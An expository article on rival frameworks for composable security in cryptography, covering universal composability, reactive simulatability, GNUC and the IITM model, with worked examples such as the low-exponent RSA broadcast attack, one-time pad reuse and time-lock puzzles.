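# Rival frameworks for composable security in cryptography

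## What a composable security definition guarantees

A cryptographic protocol is a set of programs that several parties run, exchanging messages, to accomplish a task despite an attacker, such as sending a secret, agreeing on a key or holding a sealed-bid auction. A protocol has composable security if it stays secure inside any larger system, alongside any other protocols and further copies of itself. Since 2000 cryptographers have built several mathematical frameworks that define this property precisely. The best known is universal composability (UC), which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. The frameworks share one central idea but differ in how they model computers, running time, break-ins and the resources that protocols share.

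Composable security needs its own definition because a protocol can be secure when run alone but insecure when run alongside others. RSA public-key encryption is a simple example. Each user multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product n together with an exponent e. To send a message m, a number smaller than n, the sender computes the remainder of mᵉ after division by n. This is fast with e = 3, and as far as anyone knows, recovering a random m from one such ciphertext is infeasible.

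Suppose now that a sender encrypts the same m for three recipients, whose published numbers are n₁, n₂ and n₃. An eavesdropper can combine the three ciphertexts with the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard method for rebuilding a number from its remainders, to get the remainder of m³ after division by n₁n₂n₃. Because m is smaller than each of the three numbers, m³ is smaller than their product, so this remainder is m³ itself. The eavesdropper can then recover m by taking an ordinary cube root, without factoring any of the published numbers. With toy values of 55, 391 and 1,189 and the message 42, the ciphertexts are 3, 189 and 370. The only number below 55 × 391 × 1,189 = 25,569,445 that leaves those remainders is 74,088, and its cube root is 42.

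Hastad's *Using RSA with Low Exponent in a Public Key Network* (1986) credits this attack to Blum, Lieberherr and Williams, among others. It also shows that attaching the time of sending to each copy stops the simple attack, because the three messages then differ, but an attacker who knows the times can still recover m from seven copies. Hastad's *Solving Simultaneous Modular Equations of Low Degree* points out that padding the message with random bits unknown to the attacker blocks the attack.

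Key exchange is a stronger example than textbook RSA, whose failure could be blamed on its weakness by modern standards. In key exchange, two parties, Alice and Bob, agree on a random key over a network that an attacker controls. Canetti's tutorial *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* takes any such protocol that is secure on its own and adds an instruction to reply "yes" to a message that contains the finished key and "no" to any other message. The modified protocol is still secure on its own, because the attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the key.

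Alice then encrypts an order, either "buy" or "sell" encoded as strings of equal length, by XORing it with the key. (XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.) The attacker XORs the ciphertext with "buy" and sends the result to Bob as a key-exchange message. If the order was "buy", the result is the key, and Bob replies "yes". The attacker now has both the order and the key. Canetti adds that some prominent definitions of secure key exchange do not rule out this weakness.

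Quantum cryptographers made a similar mistake with protocols they meant to use. Portmann and Renner (2014), in *Cryptographic security of quantum key distribution*, recount that early security proofs for quantum key agreement bounded what an eavesdropper could learn about the key by measuring the signals she had intercepted. About a decade after the first of these proofs, König and colleagues found a case that satisfies this bound but in which using part of the key can make the rest unsafe. If the eavesdropper waits to measure until she learns part of the key, for example because Alice used it to encrypt a message the eavesdropper already knew, she can then learn about the rest.

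One way to account for a protocol's surroundings is to write them into the security definition, with one definition for encryption to many recipients, another for key exchange followed by encryption, and so on. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, objects that such definitions keep growing and still cover only the settings that somebody thought of. He prefers to analyse a single run of the protocol under a definition strong enough that security in every other setting follows from a theorem.

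### The real system and the ideal one

The definition compares a real protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which a trusted party does the job perfectly. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no damage to it that they could not also do to the imaginary arrangement. Canetti traces the idea to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987.

Cryptographers call this trusted party the *ideal functionality*, and it serves as the specification. In *6.897*, his MIT lecture notes, Canetti describes the functionality for sending a secret message. It receives a message m from the sender, outputs m to the receiver, gives the attacker the length of m, and halts. The specification therefore allows the message's length to leak.

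Two other programs interact with the protocol. The *attacker* reads and delivers network traffic and may take over parties. The *environment* represents everything else. It supplies the parties' inputs, reads their outputs and talks to the attacker during the run. At the end it outputs one bit, its guess about which of the two systems it interacted with.

The ideal system has no network traffic for an attacker to read, so a direct comparison with the real system would fail. The definition therefore allows a *simulator*, an attacker on the ideal system that must produce whatever a real attack would have shown the environment. If a simulator can do this using only the information the specification allows to leak, the real attack reveals nothing more.

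Most protocols are secure only against attackers with limited computing time, and even those attackers may succeed with a tiny probability. Cryptographers express both limits as functions of a *security parameter* k, such as a key length in bits. An algorithm is *efficient* if, roughly, it runs in time polynomial in k, though the details differ between frameworks. A probability is *negligible* if, for every constant c, it falls below 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰ is not.

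Write EXEC(π, A, E) for the bit that environment E outputs after a run with protocol π and attacker A, and EXEC(F, S, E) for its output after a run with functionality F and simulator S. Protocol π *emulates*, or *realizes*, F if

∀A ∃S ∀E : | Pr[EXEC(π, A, E) = 1] − Pr[EXEC(F, S, E) = 1] | is negligible in k,

where A, S and E range over efficient programs. The quantity between the bars is the environment's *advantage*. A second protocol φ can stand in the place of F, so one can also say that one protocol emulates another. Rausch, Küsters and Chevalier, in *Embedding the UC Model into the IITM Model*, abbreviate this to π ≤ φ. The order of the three quantifiers matters, and frameworks have differed over it.

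Much of the UC definition's strength comes from letting the environment exchange information with the attacker after every message. In an earlier definition, which Canetti published in 2000, the environment only provided inputs at the start and collected outputs at the end. That was enough for systems in which no two runs overlap, but some natural protocols satisfy it and become insecure when two runs are active at once. In UC, the simulator has to respond to the environment during the run, and it cannot rewind the environment to take back something it has already sent. Many older proofs relied on rewinding, so they do not carry over to UC.

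Since the environment may be any efficient program, it can run any attack strategy itself. In the 2018 version of UC, Canetti proves that a simulator for the *dummy adversary*, which only passes messages between the environment and the protocol, yields a simulator for every other adversary.

The key exchange with the extra instruction now fails, as it should. The environment receives the key as Alice's output, because in a larger system some other program would receive it. It tosses a coin and, through the attacker, sends Bob either the key or a fresh random string of the same length. It outputs 1 if Bob's reply is correct. In the real system the reply is correct unless the random string equals the key. In the ideal system the simulator has to make up the reply. The key exchange functionality gives the simulator no information about the key, so it cannot distinguish the key from a random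 string, and its reply is right half the time. The environment's advantage is close to 1/2.

A proof of emulation guarantees only what the ideal functionality specifies. If a trader encrypts "buy" or "sell" letter by letter, the length of the ciphertext reveals the order. A proof that the scheme realizes the secure-message functionality is still correct, because that functionality allows the message length to leak. Portmann and Renner (2021) write in *Security in quantum cryptography* that the approach avoids defining security. It describes what should happen, and people then have to judge whether that is what they need.

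### The one-time pad, used once and used twice

The one-time pad, the XOR encryption that Alice used above, is small enough to check in full. Alice and Bob share a random 3-bit key and an authenticated channel, on which an attacker can read messages but cannot alter or forge them. The goal is a secure channel, which delivers the message and leaks only its length.

Suppose the environment gives Alice the message 101 and the key is 011. Alice sends 110, the attacker reads it and passes it to the environment, and Bob XORs it with the key and outputs 101. For any fixed message, the eight possible keys produce eight different ciphertexts, so each ciphertext has probability 1/8.

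In the ideal system, the secure channel gives Bob 101 and gives the simulator the message length, 3. The simulator tosses three coins and reports the outcome as the ciphertext. Each 3-bit string again has probability 1/8, whatever the message. Bob's output is 101 in both systems. Everything the environment can observe has the same distribution in both, so its advantage is exactly 0, even with unlimited computing power. Portmann and Renner give the same argument for messages of any length.

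This result depends on the authenticated channel. If the attacker could alter messages in transit, he could flip the last bit of the ciphertext 110 and send on 111, and Bob would output 100 instead of 101. The ideal secure channel never delivers a changed message, so no simulator could reproduce this. The one-time pad over an unprotected channel realizes a weaker functionality, in which the message stays confidential but the attacker can modify it.

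Suppose Alice reuses the key for a second message. The ideal system is now a secure channel that carries both messages and leaks their lengths. The environment picks both messages at random, say 101 and 001. With the key 011, the ciphertexts are 110 and 010. Their XOR is 100, which is also the XOR of the two messages, because the key cancels out. The environment outputs 1 if the two XORs are equal, which they always are in the real system.

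The simulator receives only the lengths of the two messages, 3 bits each, and must produce two strings from them. The XOR of the environment's messages is a uniformly random 3-bit string, independent of everything the simulator receives. Whatever strings the simulator picks, their XOR matches it with probability 1/8. This environment therefore has advantage 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, so the best advantage over all environments is at least 7/8. For n-bit messages, this environment's advantage is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which grows with n.

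Composition theorems do not guarantee security when a one-time pad's key is reused, nor should they. The proof for a single run assumes that nothing else uses the key, and a second run with the same key breaks that assumption. Runs with independent keys are separate copies of a secure protocol, so the theorems cover them.

### The composition theorem and its proof

Let ρ be a protocol that calls φ as a subroutine, where φ may be an ideal functionality. Let ρ[φ→π] be the same protocol with every call to φ replaced by a call to π. By the universal composition theorem, if π emulates φ, then ρ[φ→π] emulates ρ, under some technical conditions. It follows that if ρ realizes some functionality G, then so does ρ[φ→π].

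This lets a designer work in layers. She can write an auction protocol that uses ideal secure channels, prove it secure, and then replace the channels with any encryption protocol that realizes them, without redoing the auction proof. The guarantee also covers systems she never saw, because ρ can be any protocol, including one written later. Portmann and Renner state that composing protocols with errors ε and ε′ gives an error of at most ε + ε′, so a thousand sessions, each distinguishable from its ideal version with advantage at most 2⁻⁴⁰, are together distinguishable with advantage below 2⁻³⁰.

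The proof has two parts, a construction and a reduction. The construction starts with a system that has one copy of the subroutine. Since π emulates φ, there is a simulator S_π that fakes attacks on π while attacking φ. For any attacker A on the composed protocol, we can build a simulator S that runs A inside itself. S passes messages between A and the outer protocol ρ unchanged. The ideal system has no machines of π, so when A sends a message to one, S hands it to S_π, which produces a convincing answer.

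The second part shows that S works. Suppose some environment E can distinguish ρ[φ→π] with attacker A from ρ with simulator S, with advantage ε. A new environment E_π can then run E, A and all of ρ except the subroutine as a single program, relaying the subroutine's inputs, outputs and attack traffic to and from whatever system it faces. If E_π faces the real π, its copy of E runs exactly as it would with ρ[φ→π] and A. If E_π faces φ with S_π, the copy runs as it would with ρ and S. So E_π distinguishes π from φ with the same advantage ε, and because π emulates φ, ε must be negligible.

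The central step in the theory is to treat the rest of the system as part of the environment. This is why the environment has to be an arbitrary program that supplies inputs, reads outputs and communicates with the attacker. The definition therefore covers any larger system in which the subroutine might run.

When ρ uses m copies of the subroutine, S keeps one copy of S_π for each. The analysis then uses a chain of systems numbered from 0 to m, where system i has the first i copies of φ replaced by π. The chain starts with ρ and ends with ρ[φ→π]. If E distinguishes the two ends with advantage ε, it must distinguish some neighbouring pair with advantage at least ε/m, and that pair differs in only one copy. When m is polynomial, ε/m is negligible only if ε is, so the argument still holds.

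This sketch looks airtight, but it hides several assumptions, and the frameworks part ways over how to secure them.

The simulator S sorts A's messages into those meant for π and those meant for ρ, so it must be able to tell which machine runs which code. Hofheinz and Shoup (2011) argue in *GNUC* that in the 2005 version of UC the attacker may be unable to tell, and that the theorem as written there is therefore false. They do not think this undermines the security proofs of existing protocols.

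The new environment E_π contains E, A and most of ρ, and it must count as efficient because the assumption about π covers only efficient environments. Programs that are each efficient on their own can form a system that runs far too long, for instance by sending each other ever longer messages. A framework therefore needs a definition of running time under which combinations like E_π are still efficient.

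The proof also fixes S_π before it introduces E_π, so one simulator must work for all environments. The relay works only if the subroutine exchanges inputs and outputs with its caller alone. A public-key directory that unrelated protocols also use violates that condition, as does a key that two sessions share.

### The frameworks and their authors

Rausch and colleagues attribute the number of rival models to gaps in what earlier ones could express, overcomplicated models of computation and formal flaws in theorems. Each entry below gives the year its framework first appeared, though some have changed a good deal since. Canetti published major revisions of UC in 2005, 2013 and 2018 before the journal version, *Universally Composable Security* (2020), and the IITM model reached its full journal form in *The IITM model* (2020). UC has partly absorbed generalized UC, since *Universal composition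 with global subroutines* (Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues, 2020) handles shared setup within plain UC. The newest entry, *iUC*, is a set of conventions for writing protocols in the IITM model.

| Year | Framework | Authors | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Reactive simulatability (RSIM) | Pfitzmann and Waidner, later with Backes | Appeared independently of UC, with the same real-versus-ideal comparison |
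| 2001 | Universal composability (UC) | Canetti | The most widely used framework |
| 2006 | IITM model | Küsters | A simple machine model with few restrictions on protocols |
| 2007 | Generalized UC (GUC) | Canetti, Dodis, Pass and Walfish | Setup that unrelated protocols share |
| 2011 | GNUC ("GNUC's Not UC") | Hofheinz and Shoup | A rebuilt UC with a strict hierarchy of subroutines |
| 2011 | Abstract cryptography, closely related to Maurer's constructive cryptography | Maurer and Renner | Definitions that do not depend on a machine model |
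| 2019 | iUC | Camenisch, Krenn, Küsters and Rausch | A protocol template on top of the IITM model |

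## Reactive simulatability and the order in which simulator and environment are chosen

RSIM began as an attempt to join two ways of proving protocols secure. Cryptographers wrote proofs by hand, using reductions to show that anyone who breaks the protocol can also break a component such as its encryption scheme. Researchers in formal methods used model checkers and theorem provers, which they made feasible by replacing the cryptography with a small algebra that goes back to Dolev and Yao. In this algebra, encryption and decryption are symbols E and D with the rule D(E(m)) = m, and two expressions are equal only if the rules make them equal. Pfitzmann and Waidner (2000), in *Composition and Integrity Preservation of Secure Reactive Systems*, object that real encryption schemes guarantee much less. The standard definition requires that an attacker learn nothing about the message, but it doesn't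 restrict how ciphertexts relate to one another. One can construct artificial schemes that satisfy this definition and still invalidate a proof made in the algebra.

Pfitzmann and Waidner proposed splitting a system into two layers. The lower layer contains the cryptography, and people prove it secure by reduction. It offers the upper layer an abstract service with no keys or ciphertexts, so that automatic tools can handle everything above. The plan needs a definition of when a real lower layer may replace the abstract one, and a theorem that the replacement preserves security. A *reactive* system is one that users interact with many times. Earlier composition theorems had covered only protocols that take one input from each party and return one output.

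Their first model assumed a network that runs in synchronized rounds. They dropped that assumption the same year in *A Model for Asynchronous Reactive Systems* (2000). The description below follows Adelsbach and Steiner (2002), who give the asynchronous model in full in *Cryptographic Semantics for the Algebraic Models*, a report for the European research project MAFTIA to which Pfitzmann and Waidner contributed.

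### Ports, buffers and clocks

A machine in RSIM is a probabilistic automaton that moves to a new state and produces outputs based on its current state and inputs. Machines communicate through named ports, and the names alone determine which ports are connected, so a message written at the out-port q! is meant for the machine that has the in-port q?.

A buffer between the two ports queues the sender's messages. Some machine, not necessarily the sender or the receiver, holds the buffer's clock port. When that machine writes the number i to the clock port, the buffer releases the i-th oldest message still waiting.

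Only one machine runs at a time. When it stops, its outputs go into their buffers. If it also wrote to a clock port, the corresponding buffer releases the chosen message and the recipient runs next. Otherwise, control passes to a *master scheduler*, which in RSIM is the attacker. An attacker who holds the clock ports of a network can therefore delay messages, reorder them or never deliver them.

Cryptographers had usually let the attacker schedule everything. Adelsbach and Steiner explain that this hinders proofs, which often split one machine into parts, for instance by moving encryption into a submachine. If the attacker could schedule the traffic between the parts, he could produce orders of events that never occur in the original machine. RSIM therefore lets a machine hold the clock ports for messages between its own parts, while the attacker still schedules messages between different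 parties. On a secure channel he does so blindly, without seeing whether a message is waiting.

Each machine also has a *length function*, which limits how much of an incoming message it reads at each port. If the limit is zero, the machine ignores the port and uses no running time on it.

The model also includes two machines called the attacker A and the *honest user* H, and H plays the role of the environment in UC. Pfitzmann and Waidner separate H from the protocol's machines because those machines have prescribed programs, whereas users may do anything. A fixed list of inputs could not represent users, because they react to what they receive, and an attacker may influence what they type next. H is also separate from A because users have secrets that the system is supposed to protect from the attacker. H and A may communicate freely.

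H may connect only to the *specified ports*, which the designer chooses from the system's unconnected ports and where the system provides its guaranteed service. Typical inputs there are "send message m to id" or "pay amount x to id". The remaining ports belong to the attacker, and they include the ports through which an ideal system leaks information. Few practical protocols hide the fact that a message is in transit, so an ideal payment system might give the attacker one "busy" bit per payment. The real protocol sends several network messages instead of this bit. Because H cannot connect to the port that carries the bit, its absence does not count as a difference between the two systems.

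### One message from Alice to Bob

Adelsbach and Steiner use secure message transmission as their example. At the start, each party generates a signature key pair and an encryption key pair, and sends the public keys to the others over authenticated channels.

Suppose H now asks Alice's machine to send "buy" to Bob. The machine signs the triple (Alice, buy, Bob), encrypts the result under Bob's public key and writes the ciphertext to a network port. It writes to no clock port, so the attacker runs next, and because the network is insecure, he receives the ciphertext and decides what Bob gets. If he passes it on, Bob's machine decrypts it, checks Alice's signature and both names, and outputs "buy", from Alice, at Bob's specified port. The signature has to cover the recipient's name because otherwise a dishonest Carol who had once received a signed "buy" from Alice could encrypt it for Bob,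 and he would take it for an order to him.

The ideal system is a single machine, the *trusted host*. It stores "buy" as entry 1 in its list of messages from Alice to Bob and tells the attacker only that entry 1 exists and has length 3. When the attacker orders the delivery of entry 1, the host outputs "buy" to Bob. The specification explicitly lets the attacker deliver entries in any order, more than once or never, and see who writes to whom. A designer can add a layer that hides message lengths with padding and blocks replays with counters, and justify the result with the composition theorem, but no protocol can stop an attacker from suppressing messages.

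The simulator runs the real attacker inside itself. When the host reports that entry 1 has length 3, the simulator computes the length the signed triple would have, encrypts that many zeros under Bob's key and gives the attacker the result. It records in a table that this ciphertext stands for entry 1. If the attacker later sends the ciphertext to Bob, the simulator finds it in the table and instructs the host to deliver entry 1.

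Two events could expose the simulator. The attacker might tell an encryption of zeros from an encryption of a signed triple, which would break the encryption scheme. Or he might make a fresh ciphertext that contains Alice's valid signature on a triple naming Bob. The host would have no matching entry, but the attacker would have to forge the signature. If both schemes are secure against active attacks, either event has negligible probability. The modular proof moves all encryption into a separate machine, replaces that machine with one that encrypts zeros and looks up the intended messages, and uses the composition theorem to justify the replacement.

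### From two subsystems to polynomially many

The composition theorem of 2000 covers an outer system that uses one subsystem. Its proof has the same central step as the proof for UC, here treating the outer system as part of the honest user. A designer can apply the theorem repeatedly, but only a constant number of times.

Canetti developed his framework at the same time. The full versions of his paper and of the asynchronous model have consecutive numbers in the Cryptology ePrint Archive. Adelsbach and Steiner call his work independent and concurrent, but they find his model less rigorously defined and note that it covers only authenticated channels. They also grant that it lets one compose a polynomial number of identical systems, which theirs did not. However, his method of proving a protocol secure for one recipient and then composing the copies would not have worked for their message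 system, because each party signs with the same key for every recipient.

Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner extended the RSIM theorem in 2004. According to a table in Backes's lecture *Secure Reactive Systems, Day 2* (2006), the extension covers polynomially many subsystems, whether they are copies of one protocol or different protocols. Because of the order of the quantifiers, it does not cover every version of the definition.

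### Three orders of quantifiers

Write view_H(π, A) for everything H experiences in a run with protocol π and attacker A, and ≈ for indistinguishability. As before, F is the ideal system and S a simulator. RSIM offers three definitions of security:

- standard simulatability: ∀A ∀H ∃S : view_H(π, A) ≈ view_H(F, S)
- universal simulatability: ∀A ∃S ∀H : view_H(π, A) ≈ view_H(F, S)
- black-box simulatability: ∃S ∀A ∀H : view_H(π, A) ≈ view_H(F, S[A])

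In standard simulatability, the simulator may depend on the user. Universal simulatability, which uses the same order as Canetti's UC, requires one simulator that works for all users. Black-box simulatability requires one simulator S that works for all attackers as well. S runs the attacker A as a subroutine, written S[A], with no access to A's code. Black-box simulatability implies universal simulatability, which implies standard simulatability. Pfitzmann and Waidner took the standard version as their default.

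The two-system theorem holds for all three notions, but standard simulatability runs into difficulty when the number of copies grows with the security parameter k. Suppose we replace ideal copies by real ones one at a time. The simulator for the first copy may depend on the user, which contains all the other copies. The user for the second copy then contains the first simulator, so the second simulator may depend on the first, and so on. If each simulator needs the square of its user's running time and the original user runs for k steps, the first simulator takes k² steps, the second k⁴ and the tenth k¹⁰²⁴. The total is still polynomial for ten copies, but for k copies the exponent is 2ᵏ and no polynomial bounds the total. Under universal simulatability, every copy gets the same simulator with the same time bound, so simulating m copies takes m times as long as simulating one.

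Hofheinz and Unruh observe in *Comparing Two Notions of Simulatability* (2005) that in all known proofs for polynomially many copies, the user is chosen after the simulator, and that they do not know how to prove such a theorem for standard simulatability. This gap would close if the two notions were equivalent, and they show that the notions are equivalent for perfect security. They construct a user who picks every output at random, so that any finite behaviour of any other user occurs with positive probability. A simulator that reproduces this user's view exactly must also be exact on each of those behaviours, so it works for every user.

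The argument fails if the definition tolerates small errors. The random user imitates any particular user so rarely that a simulator could fail badly against that user and still almost never fail against the random one. Hofheinz and Unruh prove that the notions differ for statistical and computational security. In their example, the user and the attacker each send a string to a machine. The ideal machine names whoever sent the longer string, while the real machine always names the attacker. If the user is chosen first and sends at most k³ bits, a simulator can send k³ + 1, and the outputs match. If the simulator is chosen first and sends at most k⁵ bits, a user who sends k⁵ + 1 makes the ideal machine name the user, which the real one never does. The protocol therefore satisfies standard but not universal simulatability.

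### Time-lock puzzles

One could object that the ideal machine's running time in this example is not bounded in advance, because the machine must read strings of any length. Hofheinz and Unruh answer this objection with a contest of computing power instead of length. The contest relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996.

A time-lock puzzle takes a chosen amount of computing time to solve, but its creator can make it and check the answer quickly. In the 1996 proposal, the creator multiplies two large primes p and q, publishes n = pq and a number t, and asks for the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. A solver starts with 2 and squares t times, reducing modulo n after each step. No faster method is known for someone without p and q, and extra computers do not help because each squaring needs the previous result. The creator, who knows p and q, can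 first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The creator reduces 2¹⁰ = 1024 modulo 60 to get 4, then calculates 2⁴ = 16.

Hofheinz and Unruh formalize the idea with two conditions. First, for every efficient algorithm there is a constant c such that the algorithm fails on puzzles of hardness kᶜ or more, except with negligible probability. Second, for every constant d some efficient algorithm solves all puzzles up to hardness kᵈ, with answers of bounded length. So for every polynomial-time algorithm, there is another that solves harder puzzles.

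In the contest, a machine draws a hardness at random from 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2ᵏ, and gives the user and the attacker a puzzle of that hardness. The ideal machine outputs 1 if the user solves it and the attacker does not. The real machine always outputs 0. If the user is chosen first and fails from hardness kᶜ onward, a simulator can solve every puzzle below kᶜ, so the ideal machine almost never outputs 1. If the simulator is chosen first and fails from kᶜ onward, a user can solve every puzzle up to kᶜ⁺¹ and wins whenever the hardness is from kᶜ to kᶜ⁺¹. For k = 128, 8 of the 128 possible values are in that range. In general the user wins with probability at least 1/k, which is not negligible. All the protocol machines now respect a polynomial time bound fixed in advance.

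The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, while the string contest needs no assumption. Hofheinz and Unruh acknowledge that both protocols are contrived, and they leave open whether a more natural cryptographic task would separate the notions.

### What general composition requires

Lindell (2003), in *General Composition and Universal Composability in Secure Multiparty Computation*, gives a reason not to dismiss standard simulatability as a careless version of the better definition. He starts from the goal of composable security, expresses it through simulation, and proves the result equivalent to *specialized-simulator UC*. This variant differs from UC only in the order of quantifiers, which lets the simulator depend on the environment, and it is the counterpart of standard simulatability. Hofheinz and Unruh expect their separation to apply to specialized-simulator UC too.

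The weaker order is therefore exactly what a protocol needs to stay secure alongside arbitrary other protocols, and the stronger order is useful when the number of copies grows. Lindell's theorem also answers the complaint that UC is too strict. Canetti and others had shown that large classes of two-party tasks have no UC-secure protocol unless the parties receive some trusted help. By the equivalence, the same impossibility holds for any definition that guarantees general composition in Lindell's sense.

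Canetti later removed the difference between the two orders inside UC by changing what counts as an efficient environment. In 2004 he told Hofheinz and Unruh that the notions coincide in a modified version, where the environment's running time may be polynomial in the length of an extra input that is chosen after the simulator. Datta, Küsters and colleagues sketch the reason in *On the Relationships Between Notions of Simulation-Based Security*. A single environment can read part of its input as a description of another environment and run it, so a simulator for that one environment works, in effect, for all of them. Hofheinz and Unruh see no contradiction with their own result, because in their setting the user's time bound is fixed before the simulator's.

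### Who runs next, and whether a relay shows

Datta and colleagues compared the definitions more generally by writing them all in a process calculus, a formal language for communicating programs, and deriving the relations between them from a few axioms. They found that black-box simulatability is equivalent to a simpler definition with no separate attacker, in which the environment itself connects to the network. They see no technical benefit in separating the attacker from the environment in this case.

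Universal simulatability is more delicate because it depends on which machine runs when no other machine has a message to process. In the original Pfitzmann–Waidner version this default machine was the attacker or the simulator, and in Canetti's version it was the environment. Datta and colleagues give a protocol that is secure under the first version but not the second. The protocol takes a bit from the user and forwards it to the network, while its ideal counterpart forwards the bit only if it is 1. When the bit is 0, the ideal system sends nothing, so the default machine runs. If that machine is the simulator, its activation without a message reveals that the bit was 0, and it can report the bit. If the default machine is the environment, the simulator never runs and the environment can tell the two systems apart. Canetti's version is thus strictly stronger, and Datta and colleagues recommend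 that the environment always be the default machine. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner had allowed this in their 2004 version.

Datta and colleagues prove that universal simulatability implies black-box simulatability exactly when one can always insert an undetectable relay, a program that, like the dummy adversary, only passes messages along. If the relay's total running time is fixed before the environment is chosen, the environment can detect it by sending useless messages until the relay runs out of steps and drops the next one. In RSIM with its buffers, no undetectable relay exists, which contradicts a theorem that Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner claimed in 2004. If machines trigger their own buffers and the protocol is of the usual kind, however, a relay can use the length function to reject useless messages without using any steps, and the two notions coincide again.

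### What the framework was used for

The quantifier results apply to the whole family of definitions. RSIM's own contribution is mostly its link to formal proof tools, which Pfitzmann and Waidner had wanted from the start. In *The Reactive Simulatability (RSIM) Framework for Asynchronous Systems*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2004) explain that they chose automata over Turing machines to make this link possible. Many ideal systems then each reduce to one simple, deterministic automaton without cryptographic objects, which existing tools can handle.

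A second theorem from 2000 extends the results of those tools from the ideal automaton to the real system. If the ideal system satisfies an integrity property, for example that Bob never receives an order Alice did not send, then any real system that is at least as secure also satisfies it, up to the usual error probabilities.

Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner used the framework to justify the algebra of Dolev and Yao cryptographically. They specified an idealized cryptographic library, which is a trusted host that offers operations such as encryption and signatures in the style of the algebra. They also gave a real implementation of the library with a simulatability proof. Backes lists proofs based on the library for the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe and Otway–Rees protocols, which authenticate parties to each other, and for the payment protocol iKP.

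Backes, Jacobi and Pfitzmann (2006), in *Unifying Formally Verified and Cryptographically Sound Proofs of Security Protocols*, strengthened the secure message transmission above so that messages arrive in order. They used the theorem prover PVS to check the step-by-step correspondence between two deterministic systems on which the security proof rests, and to check that the specification rules out reordering. The preservation theorem then transferred the ordering property to the implementation. They call it the first formally verified proof of a security protocol that is also sound by cryptographic standards. They think a theorem prover suits this part of the proof because people make most of their mistakes in the many cases of who sends what when, which a prover can check without fatigue.

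Later frameworks kept the idea behind RSIM but dropped much of its machinery. In *GNUC*, Hofheinz and Shoup object that RSIM fixes the set of parties in advance and caps the total number of steps each machine may take. The message system of Adelsbach and Steiner has both restrictions. The number of parties n is constant, and every machine halts after T(k) transitions for some polynomial T, even if its user has more messages to send. An attacker can force a machine to halt by flooding it with junk, so the trusted host includes a "stop" command that lets the attacker shut down any party.

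## How UC, GNUC and the IITM model name machines and deliver messages

RSIM fixes its machines and their connections before a run begins. But in an open network, a server often learns that a client exists only when the client's first message arrives, and a program may open as many connections as its user asks for. UC, GNUC and the IITM model therefore let new machines appear during a run. Each model needs rules for who may create a machine and how a message reaches the right one among several that run the same program.

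The composition theorem depends on what a machine's name contains and who can read it, because the simulator in its proof has to sort the attacker's messages by machine.

A small example is enough to compare the three models. Alice and Bob run a trading program called trade. Alice's copy opens two secure channels to Bob, one for orders and one for invoices. Each channel is a separate session of a protocol called chan, so the run should end with four chan machines, two for Alice and two for Bob.

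### UC: an address that contains the program

Every machine in UC has an *extended identity*, which consists of its code, its party ID and its session ID. Alice's trading machine has the identity (trade, Alice, monday), where "trade" stands for the full text of the program. Whoever creates a machine chooses its identity, which the machine can read but never change. All machines with the same code and session ID form one session of a protocol.

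Other machines can write on three of a machine's tapes: callers use the input tape, subroutines use the subroutine-output tape, and the attacker uses the *backdoor tape*. To send a message, a machine performs an *external write*, specifying the message, the target machine, the tape and its own identity. Two flags determine whether the write creates the target if it does not exist yet and whether the target sees who sent the message.

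Alice's trading machine opens the first channel by writing "send 'buy' to Bob" on the input tape of (chan, Alice, monday-orders), with the creation flag set. No machine with that name exists yet, so the write creates one. A write to (chan, Alice, monday-invoices) creates a second machine. Later orders go to the first machine because it now exists.

Bob's channel machine can be created without any action by Bob's trading program. UC can model the network as a subroutine that Alice's and Bob's channel machines share. When this subroutine delivers Alice's message as output to (chan, Bob, monday-orders), the delivery creates that machine. Canetti notes in his 2018 text that most distributed protocols, client-server protocols in particular, start from a single machine in this way.

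If the creation flag is not set, the sender may describe the target by a condition, for example "party Bob, session monday-orders, any code". The message then goes to the oldest machine that meets the condition. If no machine meets it, the environment runs next. This is useful when the sender does not know which program the target runs.

The sender never finds out whether the target already existed. Earlier versions of UC did reveal this, which Canetti says was unintentional. In those versions, two machines with different code could not share both a party ID and a session ID. Anyone who expected Alice to open the invoices channel could first create a machine with the IDs she would use and a junk program. Alice's attempt would then fail, so another program could affect hers without sending it a message.

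### The control function

A *control function* examines every write in UC and can allow it, block it or alter it. In the test of whether the real chan emulates the ideal one, the environment stands in for the trading program, and the control function enforces the following rules, which Rausch and colleagues summarize for the 2020 version:

- The environment may write only on input tapes and only within one session ID. It states the party and the session, and the control function fills in the code, which is either the real chan or the ideal one. The environment may claim any sender identity, because it represents many possible callers.
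- The attacker may write only on the backdoor tapes of machines that already exist.
- All other machines must reveal their extended identity with every write. When a top-level chan machine sends output to a caller outside the session, the control function redirects the output to the environment and deletes the sender's code.

UC has to fill in and delete the code because the code is part of a machine's name. Otherwise the environment could tell from the names which of the two systems it faced. Because the test is restricted to one session ID, it contains either Alice's orders channel or her invoices channel, and the composition theorem covers the other.

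The full system needs the same disguise. When the theorem replaces the ideal chan with the real one, it adds a wrapper around the trading program. The wrapper redirects calls meant for the old code to the new code and puts the old code back into the sender field of every output, so Alice's trading machine still receives messages that appear to come from the program it called.

Putting a machine's code in its identity lets other machines refuse to deal with programs that lack certain properties. A designer can write a program so that these properties are easy to check, such as that it never discloses some piece of data or that it contacts only certain kinds of machines. A machine can also reveal only part of its identity by sending messages through a helper whose code visibly passes on only that part. Canetti grants that the approach may look odd, because a program can be a general interpreter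 that loads its real instructions from the first message, and no algorithm can decide interesting properties of arbitrary code.

### GNUC: a library and a path

Hofheinz and Shoup separate the name of a program from its text. Before the run starts, a GNUC system fixes a *library*, a finite table that gives the text for each program name. A machine's ID consists of a party ID and a session ID, and the session ID is a path. In simplified notation, Alice's two channel machines have the session IDs

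trade:monday / chan:orders

trade:monday / chan:invoices

Each step pairs a program name with a label. The last program name determines what the machine runs, and the steps before it record the chain of calls that led to the machine. If the last program name is not in the library, the sender gets an error message.

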